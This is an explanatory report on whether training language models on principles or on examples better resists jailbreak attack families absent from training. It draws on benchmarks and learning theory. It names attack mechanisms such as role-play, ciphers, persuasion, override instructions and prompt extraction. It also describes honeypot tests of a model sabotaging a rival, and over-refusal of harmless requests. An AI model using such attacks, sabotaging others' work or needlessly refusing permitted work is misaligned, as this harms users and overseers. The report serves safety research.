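# Do trained principles generalize to unseen attacks better than trained examples?

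## The two ways of training and what counts as an unseen attack

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across a large body of text. After this stage, a model will continue almost any text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests, and users keep looking for ways around it.

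There are two broad ways to train a model to resist attacks. Example training gives the model inputs paired with the right responses, without stating a rule. Principle training gives the model a rule or the reasons for the right response, or has the model write these out itself. The hard test for either is an unseen attack, meaning a kind of attack that the training data did not contain.

### One request, four training records

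*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) works through a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A developer could turn that request into at least four different training items.

| Kind of training | Input | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request as it stands | A one-line apology and refusal |
| Adversarial training | The request in disguise, for instance as a scene in a play | The same one-line refusal |
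| Training on reasons | The request as it stands | The network belongs to someone who has not agreed to this, getting in would invade their privacy and may be illegal, so the answer is no |
| Synthetic document training | None | A page of ordinary prose explaining that the assistant does not help people into networks they do not own, and why |

The first two rows are example training and the last two are principle training. Refusal training is the most common method, according to Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. The data set in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) is typical of the disguised version. It has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised copy, and the model learns to answer the copy with the refusal it already gives to the plain request.

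Training records that include reasons take more work to make. Wang and colleagues put a set of guidelines before each harmful request and have a language model write out step-by-step reasoning and an answer. They discard any response whose reasoning departs from the guidelines or that fails to refuse. Then they delete the guidelines from the input, so a model trained on the remaining request and reasoned refusal has to learn to produce the reasoning without them.

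The document in the last row contains no request and no reply. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue for this format in *Teaching Claude Why* because a model learns most of what it knows from documents, and learns from chat data mainly how to use that knowledge. If developers use chat data to teach a model the facts about an assistant's values, the model may instead learn that the assistant tends to make things up when someone asks about its values.

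### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of records. Take an input $x$ and a target response $y$ made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2$ and so on. The standard loss, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, write it, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

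Here $D$ is the set of records and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token given the input and the response so far. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the target text more likely. The formula treats tokens the same way whether they belong to a reason or a refusal. In refusal training, the sum runs over a few tokens of apology that are much the same for every harmful request, while in training on reasoned refusals, most of the terms come from the reasons, which change with the request. Wang and colleagues object to bare refusals because a model can learn such a simple target without using anything it knows about harm.

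Reinforcement learning has no target text. The model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and each update makes the better-rated ones likelier. The scorer is often a preference model, a second model that has learned from many comparisons between two responses which one a judge would choose. Liu and colleagues use a common variant that samples a group of responses to each input and rates each against its group:

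$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Suppose the model answers the wifi request four times, refusing twice for a reward of 1 each and complying twice for a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the refusals get an advantage of about +1 and the compliant responses about −1. If all four responses refuse, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no further training signal on that input, even if the model refused for poor reasons.

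### Attack success and over-refusal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard, or harmful outcome, from the attack, or mechanism that brings it about. Breaking into a network is a hazard. Role-play, encoding and instructions to ignore earlier instructions are attacks, and any of them can be used to produce any hazard. A model may meet a new hazard through a familiar attack, or a familiar hazard through a new attack, but only new attacks are relevant to this report's question.

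The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. It can include attempts where the model would have complied with the plain request anyway. Maple and colleagues therefore run each request with and without the attack and report the difference in the rate of acceptable responses, which they call the resilience gap. A model that responds acceptably to 90 of 100 plain requests and to 70 of the same requests under attack has a gap of 20 points.

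Benchmarks also differ in how they decide whether an attack succeeded. Some search the response for stock phrases of refusal, some ask another language model whether the response is safe, and some also check whether it is specific enough to be useful to an attacker. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that one automatic judge may count a response as a successful attack when another does not. The choice of judge can bias a comparison between the two kinds of training in particular. The refusal that Bai and colleagues arrive at in the wifi case opens by calling the act an invasion of privacy and advises against it, but it never says "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a judge that looks for those phrases would score it as a successful attack.

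A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that use dangerous-sounding words and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One pair contrasts killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with killing a person. The researchers count partial refusals separately, such as a reply that scolds the user for wanting to "kill time" at the airport and then suggests ways to do it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea to conversations of several turns.

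These tests concern risky words, so they could miss another kind of over-refusal. Maple and colleagues observe that a developer can train a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and reject it even when the content is harmless. Such a model would refuse innocent role-play, so a fair test of adversarial training also needs harmless requests in jailbreak form.

### Where a principle can enter

Most developers who train on principles start from a specification, a written document of rules and values for the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution and uses it to explain the reasons behind the company's intentions, because it expects this to make good values more likely to develop in training. But a specification can be used at four different points in the training process, and "principles" can refer to its use at any of them.

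Training may use the rule only to produce labels. A person or another model uses the rule to decide which response is right, and the model in training receives the decision without the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) puts Constitutional AI in this class. The wifi case suggests the boundary is less sharp, because the refusal in the training data mentions the neighbour's privacy, which gives the model a reason for the decision but not the principle behind it.

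The reasons may be part of the text that the model learns to write, as in the reasoned refusals of Wang and colleagues. They don't have to come before the answer or be hidden from the user. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's private reasoning in their data sets of example conversations, and they use "reasoning" there to mean the explanation the user reads.

A principle may be taught as background knowledge, which is the purpose of synthetic documents. The model then has to connect a page about respecting other people's networks to a user who wants to get into one. Kutasov and colleagues note the risk that a model learns to recite its constitution without acting on it.

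Alternatively, the model may reason about the principle at answer time, recalling the relevant rule and applying it to the request before it replies. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to do this. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, it can change the answer, but it also takes extra computation. OpenAI faults older methods for making the model respond immediately and infer the rule from labelled examples. Deliberative alignment changes both at once, so a lower attack success rate could be due as much to the extra reasoning as to the principle.

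### Four grades of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is new wording. For example, training might include the wifi request as a scene in a play, and the test might include a different request as a different scene. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* uses a test set of this kind, with 100 requests that were not in the training data but have the same format. A model could pass by having learned the format, so rewordings like these do not count as unseen attacks.

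An attack from a new family counts as unseen. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) defined an unforeseen attack on an image classifier as one that is unknown to the defence's designer and does not change the image's true label. They reserved a set of attacks for testing only. The equivalent for a chatbot is a disguise that the developer did not train on and that leaves the harmful intent intact. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies a similar test to a related problem, spotting attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each round removes a different attack family from the training data and the validation data (the part that developers use for tuning), then tests on that family alone.

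How new an attack family is depends on how attacks are classified and on what the model was trained on. Maple and colleagues use a classification that sorts single-message attacks by mechanism into four families, eight categories and seventeen finer types. Holding out a whole family is a much harder test than holding out one of the seventeen types, because a close relative of that type may remain in the training data. Wang and colleagues count persuasion, ciphers and rephrasing in the past tense as out-of-distribution attacks, which is right for a model trained only on plain requests. For a model adversarially trained on persuasion, the same persuasion test would only measure how well it handles new wording.

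The setting of an attack can also be new. A model may learn to refuse in conversation and later operate tools, with access to email or files. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. Their tool-use tests also differ from chat attacks in that no user is trying to trick the model into answering a forbidden question. They are honeypot tests, staged scenarios that offer the model a tempting way to misbehave, such as sabotaging a rival system's work to reach its own goal. Much of the strongest evidence for principle training comes from tests like these, but behaving well under temptation is a different property from resisting a hostile user, and a model could have either one without the other.

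The last grade is the adaptive attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an attacker who knows the defence and has ample resources to rework the attack against it. An ordinary test replays a fixed set of known attacks. The two tests differ more in what they measure than in how strange the inputs look. The ordinary test gives an average success rate over its fixed set, while an adaptive attacker looks for the most effective attack and needs only one weak spot.

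### Surface cues

A model that refuses every harmful request in training can still fail when a request is disguised in a new way. The usual explanation is shortcut learning, a term from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under different conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures equally well by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learns position. Testing it on more pictures from the same source wouldn't reveal this, because they follow the same pattern, but testing it on pictures with the shapes moved around would.

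Suppose the word "bomb" appears in every request about explosives in a model's training data and in no harmless request. "Refuse if the word appears" and "refuse if the answer would help someone build a weapon" then give identical responses throughout training. A model with the first rule will over-refuse when asked how to make a bath bomb, and an attack will succeed if it calls an explosive device by another name. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), when trigger words correlate with the attack label, a model trained to resist attacks can reduce its loss by relying on those words and never learn to recognise the threat.

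Liu and colleagues split an input into $X = (C, S)$, where $C$ is the intent and $S$ is the superficial features that happen to go with refusal in the training data. $S$ includes sensitive words and formatting, such as the hidden markers that chat software puts around a user's message. A jailbreak keeps $C$ and changes $S$, and an over-refusal test like XSTest does the opposite.

A model can learn to rely on cues from reasons as well as from examples, and well-chosen examples can discourage this. A developer can add the bath bomb request to the training data with a helpful answer. Liu and colleagues do this systematically by generating harmless requests that keep the sensitive words of harmful ones. This is still example training, but it no longer rewards the model for judging a request by the word alone. A model trained on reasons could learn to write a fluent paragraph about the dangers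 of weapons whenever "bomb" appears, and so refuse the bath bomb request too.

### The question in testable form

With the same data budget and the same rate of over-refusal, which training gives the lower attack success rate on held-out attack families? For a set of families $F$, one can train two copies of the same model without family $f$, one on examples ($M^{ex}_{-f}$) and one on principles ($M^{pr}_{-f}$), attack both with $f$, and average over the families:

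$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_f(M^{ex}_{-f}) - \mathrm{ASR}_f(M^{pr}_{-f})\big]$$

A positive $\Delta$ favours principle training. The same judge must evaluate both copies, and it must be able to recognise a refusal in any form.

"The same data budget" can mean the same number of records or the same amount of text. A refusal with reasons may be twenty times as long as a bare one, so matching the number of records gives principle training far more text, while matching the amount of text gives example training far more requests. A careful study would report both comparisons and account for who writes the reasons. If a stronger model writes them and the bare refusals come from a template, the study is partly comparing training with a stronger model's help to training without it.

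Held-out attack families are also harder to exclude from principle training than from a list of examples. If a specification includes a warning about harmful requests presented as fiction, the model has already been given a description of role-play attacks, so role-play is a weaker test of generalization to unseen attacks than it appears.

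## What theory predicts about cases never seen

Two bodies of theory address how a learner will handle a case unlike any in its training. In the 1980s, computer scientists wrote programs that learned a general rule from a single example by proving why the example was right. If the premises are true and the proof is valid, the rule holds for cases the program has never processed. Statistical theory covers learners that see only inputs and correct answers. It relates their error on the training data to their error on other data, and its guarantees weaken as the two kinds of data become less alike. A language model trained on written reasons does not construct proofs, so how strongly the work on proofs favors training it on principles depends on which parts of the argument still apply.

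### Learning a rule from one explained example

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, unified several earlier programs in one method. The learner needs four inputs:

- a goal concept, which defines what the program should learn to recognise;
- a training example, which is one case that fits the definition, described by its features;
- a domain theory, which is a set of rules and facts about the subject;
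- an operationality criterion, which limits the learned rule to terms the program can easily check.

The goal concept is already a correct definition, so the program has something to learn only because the operationality criterion requires it to put that definition into a form it can apply. Developers who start from a specification face a similar problem. The rule "Do not help people into networks they do not own" may be exactly right, but it does not list the features of a message that show when it applies.

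The method has two steps. In the explain step, the program uses the domain theory to prove that the example fits the goal concept, continuing each branch of the proof until it reaches something it can check directly. In the generalize step, it works backwards from the goal through the proof and collects the conditions each inference requires. It replaces particular objects and values with variables wherever the proof would still hold.

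### A box on an end table

The best-known example concerns when it is safe to stack one object on another. The goal concept is

$$\text{Safe}(x,y) \iff \neg\,\text{Fragile}(y)\ \lor\ \text{Lighter}(x,y)$$

An object $x$ can safely go on top of $y$ if $y$ is not fragile or if $x$ is lighter than $y$. The training example is a red box of volume 1 and density 0.1 on a blue end table. The description doesn't give either object's weight, but the domain theory has three rules for comparing them: weight is volume times density, an end table weighs 5 by default, and one object is lighter than another if its weight is the smaller number.

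The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. This proof uses the box's volume, its density and the fact that the lower object is an end table. It doesn't use colour, so colour is irrelevant to the conclusion.

Next the program generalizes. To conclude that $x$ is safe on $y$, it is enough that $x$ is lighter, which requires the weight of $x$ to be below the weight of $y$. The program replaces the weight of $x$ with volume times density, and the weight of $y$ with the default of 5. The values 1 and 0.1 disappear because any pair with a product below 5 would do. The 5 stays because it comes from the rule about end tables and not from this particular box. The learned rule is

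$$\text{Volume}(x,v)\ \land\ \text{Density}(x,d)\ \land\ (v\cdot d<5)\ \land\ \text{EndTable}(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Safe}(x,y)$$

The program will approve a green crate of volume 4 and density 1, although it has never seen a crate, a green object or anything of that weight.

Now suppose a learner that only compares examples sees ten safe stacks, all red boxes on blue tables, and ten unsafe stacks in other colours. The rule "a stack is safe if it is a red box on a blue table" fits all twenty. With that rule, the learner will approve a red box of volume 1 and density 10, even though it weighs twice as much as the table, and reject a white box that weighs 0.1. The first mistake corresponds to a successful jailbreak and the second to an over-refusal.

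More examples in more colours would remove this cue, but a description contains many others. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a learner might also consider whether the owners of the two objects are of different sexes. Such learners usually try simple features before complex ones, so they would have to test a vast number of irrelevant features before reaching "volume times density is less than 5". The explanation-based program finds that condition directly because the multiplication is a step in its proof.

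### What the guarantee rests on

Errors in the domain theory carry over to the learned rule. If an end table has volume 2 and density 1, it weighs 2, but the rule still assumes a weight of 5 and so classifies a box that weighs 3 as safe to stack on it. Mitchell and colleagues use this conflict between a default weight and a computed one to illustrate an inconsistent theory, from which a program can prove contradictory statements. The goal concept may also be wrong. By the definition above, a box of weight 4.9 is safe on a fragile glass end table because the box is lighter than the table. The proof would be valid and the table might still break, because valid reasoning doesn't correct a bad specification.

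Most practical subjects have no complete theory. Economists cannot prove, for example, why a certain share doubled in a year. Mitchell and colleagues think an incomplete theory could still guide a learner, for instance by suggesting that a company's cash reserves matter and its president's middle initial does not. A written specification seems able to guide a chatbot in the same way, by pointing to the relevant features of a request without settling every case.

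A theory can also be complete but too hard to use. The rules of chess determine whether any opening move is sound, but working out the proof is not feasible. People instead use approximations, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is under no threat. An approximation makes explanations feasible, but a rule derived from it may be false.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, showed how a program that had learned what a cup is could misclassify a new object. Its theory required a cup to be stable, liftable and able to hold liquid, and it had learned from suitcases that a handle makes an object liftable. A small pail with a suitcase handle across the top meets each requirement separately, so the program would call it a cup, although the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. Adding "one can drink from it" to the definition doesn't help unless the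 theory also covers how the requirements interfere with each other, and a program that checked every such interaction would be extremely slow. DeJong and Mooney propose to wait for a failure and then go back through the proof to find the step responsible. The program would then be learning from examples again, using the explanation to find what to correct.

They also found that the method of Mitchell and colleagues often generalizes too little. Their own program read a story in which a kidnapper telephones the victim's father to demand a ransom. The proof that the plan works includes the telephone call, so the method would produce a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone. A kidnapping with a ransom note would not fit, although the plan only requires that the father learn the terms. The stacking rule has a similar gap. Suppose the program knows that an ashtray weighs 1 by default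 but doesn't know its density. It can't use the learned rule to show that the ashtray can go on the table, because the original proof calculated the upper object's weight from volume and density.

Etzioni and Minton later confirmed, in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, that explanation-based learners frequently keep extraneous features of their training examples, which explanations were supposed to prevent. A proof removes the features it does not use, but when several proofs reach the same conclusion, the learner can still use one that depends on an incidental feature. A model trained on reasons for refusing one method of breaking into a network could likewise tie those reasons to that method.

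Another of DeJong and Mooney's objections applies even more directly to jailbreaks. Mitchell and colleagues assume that a programmer can list in advance which features are easy to check. DeJong and Mooney reply that the difficulty depends on the case. "Provable" is easy to check for 2 + 2 = 4 but was very hard to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, still unproved in 1986. "Asks for help with a break-in" is likewise easy to check in a plain request, and a disguise works by making that feature hard to check.

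### Rules that add no new knowledge

A deductive learner cannot learn anything that its theory does not already imply. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but call it somewhat misleading. They point out that the rules of chess imply the best strategy, yet a person who has just learned the rules still has almost everything to learn about playing well. The same argument can be made about language models trained on a wide range of text about crime and privacy, and it underlies the use of safety reasoning to draw out knowledge a model already has.

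In practice, several programs went beyond what they had proved. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, give the example of LEX2, a program that learned how to solve integrals. From its success with $\int 5x^2\,dx$, LEX2 proved when moving the constant outside the integral leads to a solution. It then treated this, without proof, as a rule for when the move is the best step. For $\int 0x^4\,dx$, the rule selects moving the zero outside, when the better step is to multiply it out and integrate zero. Safety training could lead to a similar jump from "a refusal would comply with the specification" to "a refusal is the best response", which would cause over-refusal.

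Flann and Dietterich also compared methods on chess concepts such as the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Standard explanation-based generalization rarely found the correct definition, and its success depended heavily on how the programmer had written the rules of the domain theory. Their own method explains several examples and then identifies what the explanations have in common. It needed only a few examples, though more than the standard method, and was less sensitive to how the rules were written. This result favours combining principles with examples over choosing between them.

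Even correct rules take time to use, because a program must test each one to see whether it applies. According to Holder (1990), Steven Minton found that an early explanation-based system performed worse as its rules accumulated, which Minton called the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that the total benefit of applying such knowledge has to outweigh the total effort of checking whether it applies. Their system, Prodigy, solved planning problems by search and learned rules about which choices to make or avoid. It monitored the rules in use and discarded any that took more time than they saved.

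In *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's 1988 book on Prodigy, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that the system typically kept about 20% of the rules it generated. It solved problems two to three times as fast with these rules in three small domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a workshop), which was close to the gain from hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from explaining why a choice had failed or interfered with another goal. Rules from successful choices were less useful.

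Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, argued that the method helps when the explanations are not recursive, meaning that they don't rely on other explanations of the same kind. To show how to clear a block at the bottom of a tower, for example, one must first show how to clear the block above it, and so on to the top. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks is then specific to three blocks. Unlike explanations of failure, explanations of success tend to be recursive, which would account for the pattern in Minton's results.

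Etzioni also built a program called STATIC, which analyses the definition of a problem in advance instead of learning from solved cases. It matched Prodigy in all of Minton's domains, so the theory alone could have produced the whole gain. However, these results are about speed, and the domain theories were complete and correct.

### Explanations for neural networks

By the early 1990s, researchers wanted a version of the method that could tolerate errors in the theory. In *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, Mitchell and Thrun replaced the written rules with neural networks trained to predict the effects of a robot's actions. The robot then used these networks as its domain theory when learning a new task.

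After each attempt at the task, the system uses the networks to explain the attempt by predicting, in hindsight, what happened at each step. From this explanation, it calculates how a small change in each feature of an earlier situation would have changed the final reward. These rates of change, or slopes, become extra training data, so the learner has to fit both the slopes and the rewards it observed.

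In a stacking task, an ordinary learner is told that a particular box is safe on a particular table. A learner with slopes is also told that a denser box would make the stack less safe and that a different colour would make no difference, so it can learn to ignore colour even if every training box is red.

If the networks predict badly, the slopes may be wrong and mislead the learner. Mitchell and Thrun therefore gave the slopes less weight when the predictions were poor. They measured the accuracy of a prediction at step $k$ as

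$$c_k = 1-\frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{k+1}-s_{k+1}\rVert}{e_{\max}}$$

where $\hat{s}_{k+1}$ is the situation that the network predicted, $s_{k+1}$ is the situation that occurred, and $e_{\max}$ is the largest possible prediction error. For an explanation with several steps they multiplied the accuracies. Three steps at 0.9 each give 0.9³, or about 0.73, so a long chain of slightly unreliable inferences counts for less than a short one.

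Mitchell and Thrun tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. They prepared nine domain theories of different quality by training the prediction networks on between 5 and 8,192 examples per action. The method learned the task in fewer attempts than learning from examples alone, but this advantage shrank as the theories got worse, until the two performed equally. The curves average only three runs, and Mitchell and Thrun say it is an open question whether their accuracy weighting works in general. Thrun and Mitchell (1993), in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, also reported that the method needed significantly fewer examples and worked with theories ranging from very strong to very weak.

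This is a better model for principle training than the stacking proof. The explanation gives the learner a useful bias rather than a guarantee, and the benefit depends on how accurate the knowledge is. Poor theories did no harm, but that was in a system that checked each explanation against what had actually happened and discounted the bad ones. Fine-tuning on written reasons has no such check unless the developer adds one, for example by filtering out faulty reasons beforehand.

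### What adversarial training guarantees

Adversarial training comes with a guarantee of a different kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated its objective for image classifiers as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from the distribution $D$, and $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters. The attacker can add any change $\delta$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ to the image. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the wrong label. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that makes the loss highest, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep this highest loss low on average.

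If training brings the whole expression close to zero, almost no change in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the classifier on images from $D$, including changes that never appeared in training. The objective does not guarantee anything about changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network they trained against such changes classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply once changes went slightly beyond 0.3, even though they differed from the earlier ones only in size. Yet the network held up fairly well when the limit applied to the total change in the image instead of to each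 pixel. Resistance can extend past $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes allowed in training, but we can't predict from the training objective when it will.

The guarantee also depends on finding the worst change in the set. When the researchers trained networks only on a one-step attack with large changes, the networks learned to handle that attack's typical output but had no resistance to a stronger attack within the same limits. This search is far harder for chatbots. If the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every way of putting a harmful request into a play, for example, a hundred training scenes cover only a tiny part of it. Developers therefore cannot be sure the guarantee holds even for role-play, and it does not cover ciphers, which are outside the set.

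Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, made the difference between known and unforeseen attacks precise. For an input $x$, let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be all the altered versions that the trained attacks allow and $\mathcal{T}(x)$ all the versions that the attacker can really produce. The risk of a classifier $f$ under the trained attacks is

$$L_{\mathcal{S}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

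where $x'$ is an altered input and $\ell$ is the loss. $L_{\mathcal{T}}(f)$ is the same quantity with $\mathcal{T}$ in place of $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{T}$ lies within $\mathcal{S}$, the attacker has fewer options than the developer prepared for, and the real risk is no higher than the risk in training. The attack is unforeseen if $\mathcal{T}$ contains all of $\mathcal{S}$ and more. The real risk is then at least as high as the risk in training, and the training data do not reveal how much higher.

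Dai and colleagues found a limit on the difference that depends on the classifier's internal features. Suppose $\varphi(x)$ is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before its last stage turns them into an answer. The variation of these features under the real attacks is

$$V(\varphi,\mathcal{T})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in\mathcal{T}(x)}\lVert\varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

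This is the average, over inputs, of the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same input. The bound is

$$L_{\mathcal{T}}(f)-L_{\mathcal{S}}(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(\varphi,\mathcal{T})$$

The constant $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's answer, and $\sigma$ limits how fast the answer can change with the features. If a chatbot's features for the wifi request are nearly the same whether the request is made plainly, in a play or in code, a refusal learned for one form should carry over to the others.

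Principle training might help here because learning to explain that the network belongs to someone else could push a model to represent different versions of the request alike. Example training could have the same effect if the examples include many disguises with one right response. The bound does not favour either method. Applying it also requires the variation under $\mathcal{T}$, which a developer cannot measure without knowing the attack. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a fixed relation between variation under the trained attacks and under the real ones, which is hard to justify for a completely new kind of attack.

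### The distance between training and test data

Domain adaptation is the study of learners that train on one kind of data and work on another, such as a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then serves a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation that applies to any classifier $h$ with two possible answers:

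$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

The classifier comes from a class $\mathcal{H}$, which contains every classifier the learner could produce. $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of training and test inputs, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of each that $h$ gets wrong. The term $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures the distance between the distributions:

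$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim D_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim D_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

To calculate it, one looks for the two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ in the class whose rate of disagreement differs most between training and test data ("sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach). The last term is the lowest combined error that any one classifier can reach on both distributions:

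$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)\big]$$

When $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both $D_S$ and $D_T$, so training on $D_S$ alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for $D_T$. For example, a model too weak to read a cipher cannot tell harmful coded requests from harmless ones, however well it handles plain text. When developers estimate the distance between the two distributions from samples, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.

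Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains just two classifiers for the stars and moons in Geirhos and colleagues' account of shortcuts, one that uses shape and one that uses position. They always agree in training, because each shape appears only in its own corners. In the test each shape appears in a random corner, so the classifiers disagree half the time. The distance is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and half of that is 0.5. Both classifiers have zero training error, and $\lambda$ is zero because the shape classifier is perfect on both sets. The bound is therefore 0.5 for both classifiers. The position classifier's error equals the bound, since it gets half the test pictures wrong, but the shape classifier gets none wrong.

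The bound cannot show which of two equally accurate classifiers has learned the principle, because it depends on training error and the two distributions, which are the same for both. An explanation that mentioned shape but not position would distinguish them, if the learner used it.

The bound may be of no practical use for large networks. If the class includes a classifier that perfectly separates training inputs from test inputs, and another that always gives the same answer, the two can agree on all the training data and disagree on all the test data. Half the distance is then 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. This probably happens with a cipher attack on a model trained on plain requests, because coded messages are easy to tell from plain ones. The bound doesn't predict that the model will fail, though, and the model may still do well for reasons the bound doesn't capture.

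An adaptive attacker adds another difficulty by shifting $D_T$ towards whatever inputs make the model fail, whereas $D_T$ stays fixed for inputs such as a new user's email.

### The wifi request in a new disguise

Suppose a model has learned to refuse the plain wifi request and then receives it in a disguise that was not in its training. A deductive learner would have a rule such as "refuse if the request seeks access to a network whose owner has not agreed". The rule doesn't mention style or setting, so the learner should still refuse when the request is put in a play.

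This prediction assumes that the learner has correctly understood what the user is asking for. In the stacking example, the program was given the box's true volume and density. Given a false density, it would have applied its rule correctly and still approved a dangerous stack. Jailbreaks can cause the same kind of error. A cipher hides what the user wants, and a false claim to own the network supplies a wrong fact. The deductive account therefore predicts that principles help most against attacks that add irrelevant material to a request, and less against attacks that hide or falsify the facts the rule needs.

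The min-max objective of adversarial training predicts resistance to a new disguise only if the disguise belongs to the set that training covered and training came close to finding the worst cases in that set. The distance bound allows for good performance on attacks similar to those in training, but it doesn't settle how well the model will do on distant ones. Neither implies that training on examples must fail against a new family of attacks.

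These statistical limits also apply to a network trained on rationales. It too learns from a finite set of requests, with longer target texts, and it lacks the guarantee of a deductive learner for three reasons. First, the training loss does not check whether a rationale is valid, so a false but fluent reason is as good a target as a true one. Second, the network does not derive its answer from the rationale by a fixed procedure, as the stacking program derives its rule from its proof, and may base the answer on something else in the request. Third, the network can still use irrelevant features. The stacking program could not use colour once its proof had left colour out, and the slopes of Mitchell and Thrun at least penalised a learner for relying on it, but a network can still use the word "neighbour" as its cue even if the rationale never mentions it.

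## Small experiments in which only the explanation changes

An experiment can test whether explanations affect which features a network relies on by keeping the task and rewards fixed, changing only the explanation, and observing what the network does when the features it could rely on imply different answers. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) did this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* with agents, which are programs that learn by trial and reward to act in a small simulated room.

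### Finding the odd one out

The room contains four objects, and the agent earns a reward for picking the unique one. In the basic task, only one feature matters in each episode. One object might be the only green one, while the shapes, textures and positions come in pairs. The agent has to compare all four objects, because a triangle that is unique among three of them may have the same shape as the fourth.

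Some agents also learn to predict short texts during training. When the agent stands next to an object, the text describes it, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the choice, the text explains the result, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents start with no knowledge of language and never see the texts as input. Predicting them is an extra task, and in the two-dimensional version of the room the total loss is roughly

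$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + L_{\text{image}} + 0.033\,L_{\text{text}}$$

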